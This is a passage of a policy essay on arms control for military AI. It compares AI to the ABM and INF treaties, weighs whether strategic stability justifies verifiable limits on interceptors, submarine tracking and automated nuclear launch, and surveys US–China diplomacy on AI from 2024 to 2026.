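| Rough parity | In offensive forces | At zero for each side | Uncertain and changing | Very uneven |
| Slow breakout | Years, because of the radars | Years of testing and production | Possibly hours or days | Usually years, perhaps less with mass production |

AI software almost entirely fails to meet the first condition. A program that finds missile launchers runs on ordinary computers, and its owner can copy it at almost no cost. It may also differ only slightly from one that counts lorries for a transport company. The negotiators of 1972 addressed a similar difficulty by banning tests in an ABM mode, but a military can test much of its software on recorded data indoors, where satellites can't observe it.

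Such software still needs physical equipment. Satellites can detect other satellites, large radars and interceptor silos, and a seabed sonar array needs ships to lay it. But AI can change how effective each piece of equipment is. In the earlier example, raising the hit rate from 55 to 80 per cent made 100 interceptors as effective as 200. If better software did this, a country could double the strength of its defence without exceeding a limit on the number of interceptors.

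The ABM Treaty covered any system "to counter strategic ballistic missiles", so an interceptor would still have fallen under the definition if AI had improved its software. General-purpose sensors are harder to classify, because the same radar satellite can map floods and track mobile launchers. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years about the Krasnoyarsk radar, even though it had only one purpose.

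A shared view of the danger may be slow to develop, as it was in the 1960s. Kosygin rejected limits five years before his government signed the ABM Treaty. The United States was ahead in the relevant technology at the time, but it expected that the Soviet Union could offset any advantage by adding warheads. An American government that believed AI would give it a lasting lead would have less reason to bargain, and officials could disagree about whether the seven-month lead that Pimpale estimates would be temporary or decisive.

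Starting from equal numbers mattered less than might be expected. The INF Treaty took unequal forces to zero, and under the 1972 ABM Treaty each side kept a different kind of defensive site. Each government needed confidence that the other could not gain an advantage from the limits. Interceptors would be difficult to limit today because the United States plans far more of them than any rival and would be giving up more. A bargain might have to trade limits on interceptors for something else, as the ABM Treaty came with an agreement on offensive missiles.

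Software and equipment may differ most when it comes to breakout. A government could send a new tracking program to thousands of computers in a day, without warning. The program would not help much without sensors, which would take years to build and deploy. The danger is greater if the sensors already exist for another purpose. A country with hundreds of commercial radar satellites might then gain a tracking network through a software update, much as the negotiators of 1972 feared that a country might turn early-warning radars into the basis of a national defence. The negotiators never had to consider factories that can make 20,000 satellites a year, which would shorten the warning further.

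Both treaties also had the advantage that two governments owned nearly all of the relevant weapons. By 2019 that was no longer true of intermediate-range missiles. It is not true of AI or radar satellites either, and some of their owners are companies.

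## Whether stability alone justifies binding limits

The ABM and INF treaties limited weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union already controlled, and neither government signed because it doubted that control. Similar reasoning could justify limits on military AI, even if the AI always does what its operators direct.

### The argument and its origins

The argument has four premises:

1. Obedient AI can still weaken a rival's second-strike capability, or shorten the time its leaders have to decide.
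2. Each government would rather that both sides gave up such uses of AI than that neither did and both feared a first strike.
3. Neither government can safely give them up alone, because the other might take advantage.
4. A binding limit that each side can check removes this danger, so restraint becomes rational for both.

If all four are true, rival governments have good reason to accept binding limits on some military uses of AI.

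The reasoning is older than modern AI. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote that the military relationship between enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control*, 2009). They wrote that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, reducing the costs and risks of arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes.

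In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) wrote that this common interest "does not depend on trust and good faith". He thought enemies might even reach an understanding more easily if they admitted their distrust. In an example that fits AI closely, he suggested that two countries wanting their mobile missiles to stay hidden on the railways could both agree to give up certain surveillance techniques.

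None of the four premises is about alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. An obedient AI system could help make a first strike possible, just as an obedient bomber crew could. If AI sometimes disobeyed, governments would have a further reason for limits, but the argument does not depend on it. Obedience would even make a limit slightly easier to keep, because a government could order its systems to respect the limit and expect them to do so, although its rival would still have to find out whether it had given the order.

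### Whether the danger is real or only feared

The premise that AI can weaken retaliation is more convincing for countries that rely on mobile launchers, noisier submarines or a small arsenal than for the United States. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher, argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, regardless of what it can actually do.

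If unfounded fear is the main danger, better information might be enough to remove it. Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume that the greatest risk comes from a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals' AI can do. She suggests that faster and more open progress could make relations more stable. But a government that showed how its software found mobile launchers would teach its rival to hide them. It could safely reveal that it had few interceptors or tracking satellites, and a limit on those would also give the rival some assurance about the future.

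### Governments that want to be able to disarm an enemy

Advocates of damage limitation reject the premise that each side would prefer mutual restraint, because they want their own country to be able to destroy as many enemy weapons as possible if deterrence fails.

Suppose a government sees a 1 per cent chance each year of a nuclear war in which it would lose 100 units. Its expected loss is 1 unit a year. If AI helped it destroy enough enemy weapons to cut its losses in a war to 40 units, its expected loss would fall to 0.4 units a year. But the government would be worse off if its rival's fear raised the annual chance of war above 2.5 per cent. The calculation also counts only the government's own losses, not everyone its first strike would kill.

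The United States also promises to defend its allies. An enemy might attack one of them if it thought no American president would start a nuclear war in response. The strategist Colin Gray therefore argued in 1980 that Washington could not accept a level of crisis stability that ruled out using strategic nuclear weapons first. Jervis quotes Gray in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* but disagrees. Jervis argues that even a limited war could escalate by accident, and that this risk deters an attack on an ally even if the United States cannot disarm the attacker. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes.

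An obedient AI system in that officer's place would not have fired. Obedient AI might therefore remove some of the risk of accidents that Jervis relies on, though false alarms and human misjudgements would remain. Schelling and Halperin accepted that making escalation less likely could make local wars more likely, but thought this could be reasonable in exchange for a lower risk of total war.

Jervis argues that the case for stability has another weakness, which is that states usually go to war over political aims. He says it is hard to find a war that both sides would have called off as soon as it began. Limits on AI would not settle a dispute over Taiwan, but they could still matter during one, when a vulnerable arsenal would give leaders another reason to strike.

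### Why a leading state might sign

A government that expects to lead in AI may see no reason to accept limits. Pimpale lists a treaty as one option for a state that is falling behind, but doubts that the leader would join if only the other side stood to gain. He adds that earlier arms control worked only when the burdens were similar for both sides.

The leading government's choice depends partly on how sure it is of staying ahead. Suppose refusing limits would be worth 30 units to it if it won the competition and minus 100 if it lost, while agreeing to limits would be worth zero. It should refuse if its chance of winning is more than about 77 per cent. At 90 per cent, it would expect to gain 17 units by refusing.

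That figure leaves out what the rival would do in the meantime. It might build more missiles, put them on higher alert or sabotage the leader's AI programme. If these countermeasures left the leader 10 units worse off, the expected gain would fall to 7. The years before the leader could use its advantage would also be dangerous, because the rival might attack while it still could. A 10 per cent chance of a nuclear war that left the leader 100 units worse off would turn the gain of 7 into a loss of 3.

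With a 5 per cent chance of war, refusing would still be worth 2 units, so the case for signing depends on guesses that officials could easily dispute. Governments would probably find it easier to agree before either knew who would lead. They could also combine several limits in one agreement. Schelling thought that a measure's bias towards one side may seem larger than its benefit to both when negotiators consider it alone, but that the biases in a package tend to cancel out.

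### Whether a state could protect itself without a treaty

Some strategists propose that a state make its own forces and AI industry harder to attack, as in RAND's proposal to "ride out" a rival's AGI. This requires no agreement with the rival or trust in it. Schelling also favoured weapons that were good at surviving an attack and poor at starting one, and thought such a policy might be worth following even if the other side did not.

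Giving up weapons unilaterally is riskier than protecting them unilaterally. A country can make its submarines quieter whatever its rival does, but if it stops building tracking satellites, its rival may keep building them. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge 2026) argues that rivals have repeatedly failed to match American restraint. After the Cold War the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons, reduced its arsenal and delayed new weapons, and China later began a major build-up. Dodge uses this history to argue against American arms control as usually practised, but it also supports the premise that neither side can rely on unilateral restraint.

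Restraint can last for a while without a treaty. When Schelling wrote in 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union had both suspended nuclear tests without a formal agreement. Each could expect the other to resume if it did. Schelling saw this as a form of arms control, and suggested that governments might act with restraint and invite the enemy to do the same. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. Two years later, a treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where the two sides could detect them without inspections.

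Relying on self-protection alone can also require a state to build more warheads. In the earlier calculation, interceptors that stopped half of a state's surviving warheads doubled the arsenal it needed from 500 to 1,000. A limit that kept its rival from building those interceptors would let the state stay at 500. The rival would then face fewer warheads, so limits and self-protection can work together.

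### When inspections reveal too much

The premise that a checkable limit makes restraint rational has a serious difficulty. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) starts from the puzzle that two rivals could save money by agreeing to the outcome an arms race would produce instead of racing, yet they seldom do. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, since a government could prove its compliance by letting the other side look everywhere.

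Inspectors may learn more than whether a state is complying with an arms agreement. A visit to a missile base might show both that it contains no banned weapons and how to attack it. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned to attack or outbuild the other.

Coe and Vaynman express the first requirement as an inequality. Without their small discount for future gains, it is:

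(p + t(1 − p)) × R ≥ p × G − k

- p is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period.
- t is the chance that the other side detects the programme before it succeeds.
- R is the benefit of the agreement that the cheater would lose if exposed.
- G is what the cheater would gain from the new weapons, compared with having no agreement.
- k is the cost of the programme.

The left side is the expected punishment for cheating. The other side learns of the programme if it succeeds or is detected. The right side is the temptation to cheat. Suppose R is 50, G is 100 and k is 2. If the programme has a 20 per cent chance of success, inspectors need at least a 20 per cent chance of detecting it. If AI doubled the programme's chance of success to 40 per cent and nothing else changed, inspectors would need at least a 60 per cent chance of detecting it.

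Suppose that inspections able to detect more than 40 per cent of violations would also reveal where the inspected country hides its missiles. In the slower case, the two sides could agree on inspections that detect between 20 and 40 per cent of violations. In the faster case, no level of inspection would satisfy both sides.

### Evidence from earlier negotiations

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, and spies and newspapers could follow their construction. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have exposed how few military supplies it had.

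Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of a coup. Inspectors wanted to enter his palaces and question the office that both hid weapons programmes and protected him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so the fear was reasonable. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

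The INF negotiations show that better procedures can sometimes allow inspections without exposing military secrets. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. It devised a sensor for the one Soviet plant that the treaty opened to permanent inspectors. The sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

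Coe and Vaynman chose these cases because they differed widely, and interpret them partly using what officials wrote about their own motives. The cases show that fear of exposure can prevent agreements, but not how often it was the main reason. Arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the problem is important even if other causes also mattered.

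AI could make inspections more dangerous. Photographs and measurements from a visit could help train software to recognise the inspected country's launchers, which is one of the main problems an attacker faces. An inspector who examined a tracking program could also learn how to fool it.

AI could also make some inspections unnecessary by helping governments find interceptor silos or radar construction in satellite images. Coe and Vaynman think better sensors help explain why arms control became more common in the later twentieth century. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded a few years later, once satellites could count missile silos. But a satellite that can count every mobile launcher might also help an attacker target them. Counting interceptors is much safer, because knowing where they are does not help an attacker find hidden nuclear missiles.

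A limit also does not need perfect enforcement if both sides have secure arsenals. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance less. For the same reason, ten secret interceptors would matter little against a country with hundreds of surviving warheads but a great deal against one with five.

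### Gray's claim that arms control must fail

Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control must fail between hostile states. On his view, two states hostile enough to need limits won't give up weapons that matter to them, and by the time they are willing to, the danger has passed. The strategist Keith Payne summarises this argument in his foreword to Dodge's study.

The INF Treaty fits this pattern fairly well, since it followed Gorbachev's attempt to improve relations with the West. Jervis, who favours arms control, credits political change inside the Soviet Union for much of the progress at the end of the Cold War. The ABM Treaty fits less well, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 while supporting opposite sides in the Vietnam War.

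Shared interests other than stability may explain how the superpowers reached arms control agreements during the Cold War. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, finds that the search for strategic stability does not fully explain their negotiations. He argues that they also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance, which both feared could lead to war between them. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, identifies disarmament, stability and advantage as the three purposes and argues that the Nixon administration combined them in the ABM Treaty.

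This history weakens the claim that stability alone will persuade governments to sign, but it does not show that stability is a bad reason to sign. A government may refuse an agreement that is worth having for stability alone until the agreement also offers lower spending or some advantage over its rival. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, likewise treats adversaries' willingness to negotiate and proof of compliance as separate problems.

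Dodge's warning about cheating is harder to answer. She argues that hostile states ignore agreements when they become inconvenient, while the United States observes even their "spirit". The Krasnoyarsk radar and, if American intelligence was right, the 9M729 missile support her claim about hostile states. She also argues that American missile defences do not drive Russian weapons programmes, noting that the two countries agreed to reduce their offensive forces soon after the United States left the ABM Treaty. But Russia later built the Poseidon torpedo, apparently in response to those defences, so that agreement does not settle the question.

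The risk of cheating is a reason to choose limits that would leave a country safe even if its rival broke them. Payne writes in the foreword that Dodge recommends a "red team" to test American negotiators' assumptions for wishful thinking. The team could ask how much damage a violation might do before anyone noticed it.

### What a treaty adds to voluntary rules

No court could force a nuclear power to obey a limit on its weapons. The main penalty for breaking either a treaty or an informal understanding is the other side's response, so making a limit legally binding adds less constraint than the word "binding" suggests.

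| Arrangement | What it adds | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal restraint | Can begin at once | Either side can stop without notice | Nuclear test suspension, 1958–61 |
| Political declaration | A public rule | Nobody has to prove compliance | Statements that humans will control nuclear use |
| Confidence-building measure | Information and contact in a crisis | Does not limit weapons | Hotlines and notice of missile tests |
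| Treaty without inspections | Agreed definitions and notice of withdrawal | Covers only what each side can observe for itself | ABM Treaty |
| Treaty with inspections | Evidence that satellites cannot provide | Inspectors may learn military secrets | INF Treaty |

Confidence-building measures help most with the danger that leaders will have too little time to decide. Advance notice of a missile test can prevent a false alarm, and a hotline lets a leader ask about a strange signal. But neither would protect a mobile launcher from a rival that had found it. A pledge not to track missile submarines would not help much either, because a crew usually cannot tell whether a quiet submarine is following them.

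Ratification adds a legislature's approval to a limit, which makes it politically harder for a later government to abandon. A treaty also requires officials to define what they are limiting, and a withdrawal clause can give the other side months of warning. But in the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote, so a minority can block it. The Senate rejected a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1999. Dodge notes that the United States has observed the ban anyway. A rule can therefore sometimes survive without ratification, though a president could abandon it more easily.

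Writing precise limits also takes time, and technology may change in the meantime. Schelling warned that a satellite designed to provide reassuring warning could turn out a year later to be a "vicious targeting aid". For informal limits, he preferred simple distinctions that both sides would recognise, such as no nuclear tests at all rather than none above a certain size. A treaty can draw finer distinctions, but detailed rules about software would become outdated especially quickly.

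Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, writes that negotiated, legally binding and verified agreements arguably prevented a worse nuclear arms race. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that the Cold War model can work for three nuclear peers. If the United States and Russia accepted equal limits and China built up to the same level, the United States would have half as many weapons as Russia and China combined. Perry World House therefore looks for cooperation on AI and nuclear weapons outside traditional treaties. It also argues that militaries adopt AI slowly enough for an agreement reached now to remain useful for years.

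The case for restraint depends more on whether rivals can verify compliance with a limit than on whether the limit is ratified. An unratified limit on interceptors that satellites can count would reassure a rival more than a ratified promise about secret software. Ratification matters more when a government must make changes that are slow to reverse, such as dismantling interceptors, because it needs to know that the other side will keep its commitment after that side's present leaders leave office.

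### Limits on weapons and uses, not on AI itself

Schelling thought each weapon needed its own analysis, because having fewer weapons does not always make war less likely. Each use of AI also needs its own analysis. Software that finds launchers can weaken deterrence, while software that helps hide them can strengthen it, and both might come from the same research. A general limit on AI development would restrict both, along with AI that could detect false alarms.

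Binding limits on military AI would also be much harder to check. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses are often identical, so inspectors would have to examine a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones. Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that leading states and companies make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by running it on distinct hardware.

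The argument from stability is strongest for limiting weapons and sensors that threaten a country's ability to retaliate and that a rival can see, such as large numbers of interceptors. It also supports limits on some practices, such as trailing missile submarines or letting a computer order a nuclear launch, although these limits are harder to check. An agreement could let a country improve its AI while limiting the equipment it would need to use that AI in a disarming strike.

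Pimpale also mentions limiting the computing power that states use for military research. Stability would be a reason for this if AI let a country design and build weapons faster than its rivals could respond. But the country would still have to put satellites into orbit or dig silos, and a limit on those would be easier to check than a limit on what its computers were calculating. Neither limit would reliably stop a country from finding more launchers in data it already had. Preventing that would mean restricting the development of image recognition and similar software everywhere, including in hospitals and farming, when tunnels and decoys could reduce the danger more cheaply.

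## Which limits could be checked, and where negotiations stand

Six limits could reduce the dangers that obedient AI creates. Some would protect a rival's weapons, while others would give its leaders more time or make a misunderstanding less likely. In the table, "breakout" means the time between breaking a limit and gaining a useful advantage from doing so.

| Limit | Danger it would reduce | What the other side could observe | Breakout | Who would give up most |
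|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on interceptors in orbit | Missile defences that stop a weakened retaliation | The number of satellites, but their purpose only through inspections | One year to more than ten, depending on production | United States |
| Patrol sanctuaries, or a ban on trailing | Loss of missile submarines | Ships and aircraft easily, submarines and drones only sometimes | Days to enter, months to find the submarines | United States |
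| Limits on missiles close to a rival | Too little time to decide | Launchers and bases on land, very little at sea | Days, if the missiles already exist | United States if the rule is about distance, China if it is about range |
| No interference with nuclear command systems | Blocked retaliation, or panic over an intrusion | Approaches to satellites, but hacking only if the victim finds it | Minutes, if the attacker already has access | Probably the state with the best hackers |
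| Human control of nuclear launch | Automatic launch on a false alarm | Almost nothing | Minutes | States that doubt their forces would survive |
| Rules for incidents between autonomous systems | A collision or shooting that grows into a war | Most encounters in the air and on the surface | Immediate, but with little to gain | Nobody gives up much |

### Interceptors in orbit

The United States wants a defence against a few North Korean missiles, while Russia and China want to be sure that their surviving missiles would get through. The American Physical Society's figures suggest that a cap on interceptors could satisfy both aims. A cap of 2,000 would allow a thin defence against North Korea but is far below the 25,600 interceptors needed to stop every missile from a Russian submarine.

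The same cap would reassure China less. Chinese mobile launchers that survived an attack would fire one missile at a time from scattered places, and 2,000 interceptors might be able to engage each missile. China would have reason to ask for a lower cap, which could leave the United States with almost no orbital defence against North Korea.

A country that built 2,000 interceptors a year would need almost 12 years to go from 2,000 to 25,600. At 20,000 a year, the rate Pimpale's plan would require, it would need about 14 months. If each interceptor weighed one tonne, launching the extra ones would take 236 launches of a rocket that could carry 100 tonnes, and nobody could hide that many.

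The owner could more easily hide what the satellites were for. Radars and telescopes can count objects in orbit, but an interceptor in its housing might look like a communications satellite, and a country with thousands of commercial satellites could mix the two. Inspectors at the launch site could look for fuel. An interceptor that has to reach 4 kilometres a second, with exhaust that leaves at 3, needs fuel for this share of its mass:

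1 − e^(−4/3) ≈ 0.74

Communications satellites in low orbit normally carry much less fuel than interceptors would. Inspectors could therefore check for large amounts of fuel without examining the electronics, and they would not have to check every satellite. If a tenth of the satellites awaiting launch were interceptors, checking 30 at random would give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. Companies would still have to let foreign officials near their rockets for these inspections.

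### Patrol areas for submarines

A ban on trailing missile submarines would be very hard to enforce, because the submarines would seldom detect that they were being followed. A sanctuary, an agreed area closed to the other side's attack submarines and underwater drones, would be somewhat easier to police. The defender could search it with active sonar and seabed arrays, and would only have to show that an intruder was there, not that it was trailing a submarine.

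A round sanctuary of 3 million square kilometres would have a radius of about 980 kilometres. An attack submarine moving at 20 kilometres an hour could reach the centre in two days but would then probably need months to find its targets, as in Stefanick's example. If both sides respected the sanctuary in peacetime, an attacker that entered it just before a war would gain little.

An enemy would also know to look inside the sanctuary. Covering 1 million square kilometres would take only a tenth as many sensors as covering the 10 million square kilometres in the earlier example, so the sanctuary would have to be large. China's would probably include much of the South China Sea, where the United States and several of China's neighbours insist on their right to sail.

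The United States has little need for a sanctuary, because its submarines hide in the open ocean. By agreeing to one, it would give up a way to threaten Russian and Chinese submarines, so it would want something else in return.

### Missiles close to a rival

In the earlier warning example, a leader had 12 more minutes to decide when the missile's flight took 30 minutes instead of 10, while AI saved at most four minutes.

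Satellites can find launchers and bases on land, although the dispute over Russia's 9M729 showed that they cannot measure a missile's range. Agreeing on a fair rule would be harder. China's intermediate-range missiles are on its own territory, far from the American mainland, so a limit on how close to the other country missiles may be based would mainly keep American missiles out of Asia. A ban by range, like the one in the INF Treaty, would require China to give up some 300 launchers. A deal might combine the two rules, but if a country only withdrew its mobile launchers, it could fly them back within days.

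A rule that kept missile submarines away from a rival's coast would matter just as much, but a government could check it only by finding the submarines. If its sensors could do that, the submarines would have lost the concealment that makes them valuable.

### Command networks

Two governments that promised not to hack each other's nuclear command systems would first have to agree which networks the promise covered. A full list would show a rival what to attack, but a shorter one would leave out many of the ordinary military networks that feed into the nuclear system. A government that later found an intruder would struggle to prove who was responsible.

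Interference with early-warning satellites is easier to check for, since both sides can track whatever approaches them. Suppose each side agreed to keep its spacecraft at least 100 kilometres from the other's early-warning satellites. If one crossed that line and kept approaching at 10 metres a second, the other side would have almost three hours to ask about it. A missile fired from the ground would give far less warning.

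A rule against hacking would not cover physical strikes. In the Arms Control Association editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball, the American group's director, warns that autonomous weapons could strike infrastructure connected with nuclear weapons and provoke nuclear retaliation. He writes that India launched an attack of this kind in its 2025 war with Pakistan. A government could order such a strike for conventional reasons, such as destroying an air base, without realising that the base also had a nuclear role.

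### Incidents between autonomous systems

In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea, without limiting any weapons. They promised to keep a safe distance and not to simulate attacks on each other, and their officers met regularly to review incidents.

Drones may need similar rules even if they obey perfectly. Suppose one navy orders its drones to follow foreign vessels at 300 metres, and another orders its drones to ram anything that comes within 500 metres. Both drones follow their orders, and they collide. The two navies could prevent this by agreeing on a minimum distance, a recognisable signal and a phone number to call before anyone shoots. Obedience would then help, because each navy could write these rules into its drones' instructions.

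Both sides could record most encounters in the air or on the surface and compare the recordings afterwards, and neither would gain much by breaking rules for these encounters. Such rules would do little to protect missile submarines, because a drone secretly following one will not signal its presence.

### Why software is harder to check than equipment

Suppose two countries agree that their radar satellite software may map floods but not track missile launchers. Inspectors visit a ground station and find only the permitted program. They could confirm that it was the program its owner had declared by calculating its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. But the hash would not show whether another computer held a banned program, and one remaining copy could replace any that the inspectors deleted.

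The owner could also change the permitted program the day after an inspection. If engineers updated it every week and inspectors came every three months, the inspectors would see about one version in 13. Continuous monitoring would catch the versions in between, but only on computers the owner had declared.

Permitted and banned programs can be almost identical, so inspectors might test whether the permitted one recognizes launchers in pictures. An owner who expected the test could train the program to ignore launchers so that it passed, then restore the ability later.

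Equipment takes longer to build than software and is much harder to copy or hide. Exercises may reveal even more. Perry World House argues that militaries usually gain an advantage from a new technology by working it into their training, doctrine and routines rather than by inventing it. A navy that planned to attack several missile submarines at once would want to practise the timing and communications at sea, even if it had developed its software in secret. Governments could agree to announce large antisubmarine exercises and limit their size. A navy could practise partly in simulators, but its commanders would then have less reason to trust the plan.

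Commercial AI may also make some talks easier. Perry World House notes that some of the standards and methods for testing AI are already public because private companies developed much of the technology. Negotiators could use these to discuss questions such as how often a warning system raises false alarms, without revealing a secret military program. They could not use them to prove which system a rival was using.

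### Steps taken and lost since 2024

| Step | Whom it binds | Effect on whether forces survive |
|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement on human control, November 2024 | Nobody | None |
| UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, late 2025 | Nobody | None |
| Expiry of New START, February 2026 | It bound the United States and Russia until then | Removes a limit on the warheads available for a first strike |
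| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, May 2026 | Nobody, though the treaty itself remains in force | None |
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Nobody, since it is a political promise to talk | None |
| Reported Trump–Xi understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Nobody | None |
| China–Russia–US declaration, November 2026 | Nobody, since it is a political promise to talk | None so far |

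### Pledges of human control

Chris McGuire, a former American official, suggested in mid-2021 that the United States rule out using AI to decide on nuclear war. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, he recalls that Pentagon officials found the idea odd because they could not see why anyone would do that. The United States made the promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and Britain and France made similar ones later that year. The American promise was easy to make because officials did not want to use AI this way.

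Getting China to make a similar statement took about two more years. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House (quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*). The Chinese summary of the meeting included the same point. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House, told ChinaTalk that he would not call this an agreement, although it showed that the two countries had the same intent.

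The 2022 American pledge is broader than the 2024 statement with China. It requires a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision, so it could apply to warning and analysis as well as to the launch order. The 2024 statement mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a president who ordered a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported an attack would not violate it.

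Neither pledge keeps AI out of nuclear command. McGuire thinks a complete ban would be a serious mistake because he expects AI to be very useful for early warning. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026) quotes the head of US nuclear forces, who in March 2026 called AI "integral" to his command's mission because it helps analyse large amounts of data.

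Vaddi thinks verification is the hardest part of putting these statements into practice. Each government would have to understand how the other's military uses AI, which is a closely guarded secret. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to make a formal, ideally binding, commitment to human control and to discuss technical "firebreaks" that would prevent AI from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. One firebreak might be a launch circuit that no computer could complete until a person turned a key. A government could show a rival a model of this circuit, but the rival couldn't tell whether the real command post had a second circuit without a key.

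In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems. More than a hundred states voted for it, but the United States and Russia voted against. The resolution is only a recommendation, and following it would require the most change from states that already have nuclear weapons.

### New START and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. According to Perry World House, the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's build-up were the main obstacles to keeping limits in place after February 2026. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reported that President Trump has said he wants a "new, improved and modernized" agreement that includes China.

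The end of New START's limit on deployed warheads could affect the survival of China's forces, although China was never a party to the treaty. American submarines now carry up to 280 Trident missiles, with three or four warheads on each. Each missile can carry eight, so fully loaded submarines would have up to 2,240 warheads. The barrage described earlier, against all of China's dispersed launchers, would require almost exactly that many if the road network were dense and tracking were perfect.

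To attack the mobile launchers, the United States would need enough suitable warheads, would have to load them as each submarine came into port, and would have none left for China's silos. New START would have prohibited it from deploying that many. A new cap on warheads would therefore protect mobile launchers without anyone having to inspect the software used to find them.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges its members to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith, but it sets no numerical limit or deadline for the nuclear powers. Its members review it about every five years. The May 2026 review conference in New York ended without an agreed document, even after the chair had cut the draft to the treaty's most basic principles. It was the third review in a row to end without agreement. The NPT still binds its members, but the conference produced no new commitment on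 arsenals or AI.

### The US–China dialogue on AI

China and the United States last held formal nuclear arms control talks in November 2023. China declined to continue them because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The two governments also held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but these were not thought to have covered nuclear decisions.

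In September 2026 Trump and Xi met in Washington and set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House described its purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The two leaders also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's foreign ministry said the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

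Trump did not offer to limit American AI. He told reporters that the United States was ahead by "at least a year" and that a country in the lead does not open its technology to its rival. A president who believes the lead is that long has more reason to refuse limits than one who accepts Pimpale's estimate of seven months.

On 10 November, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings. The incident channel might help with these if, for example, a civilian AI system accidentally broke into a military network and its government wanted to explain. In a nuclear alarm, the channel would have to connect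 people with the right authority within a minute or two.

### The Shenzhen meetings

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported Xi's view that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control". The two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". The Chinese account uses this term for relations in general, including trade, drugs and Taiwan, so the plan may not address whether either side could survive a first strike.

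The next day Bessent went further, telling CNBC that both presidents had agreed humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Report's *Trump and Xi agree to restrict AI use in military operations* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Xi's remark, as Xinhua reported it, is consistent with Bessent's account but does not mention military decisions.

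Bessent's two descriptions would also lead to different rules. Warships already have guns that can fire automatically at an incoming missile, because a crew would be too slow. A rule that required a human in every military decision might ban these guns, while a rule about "major" actions probably would not. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

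Even a precise rule of this kind would not reduce the danger to second-strike forces. A president could use AI to find every mobile launcher in China, study the results for a week and order an attack in person. That would be consistent with what the two leaders reportedly agreed, because a human would have made the decision.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details of their content or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The announcement was a change for Trump, who had argued that regulating AI would help China catch up. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its lead.

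### The talks with Russia

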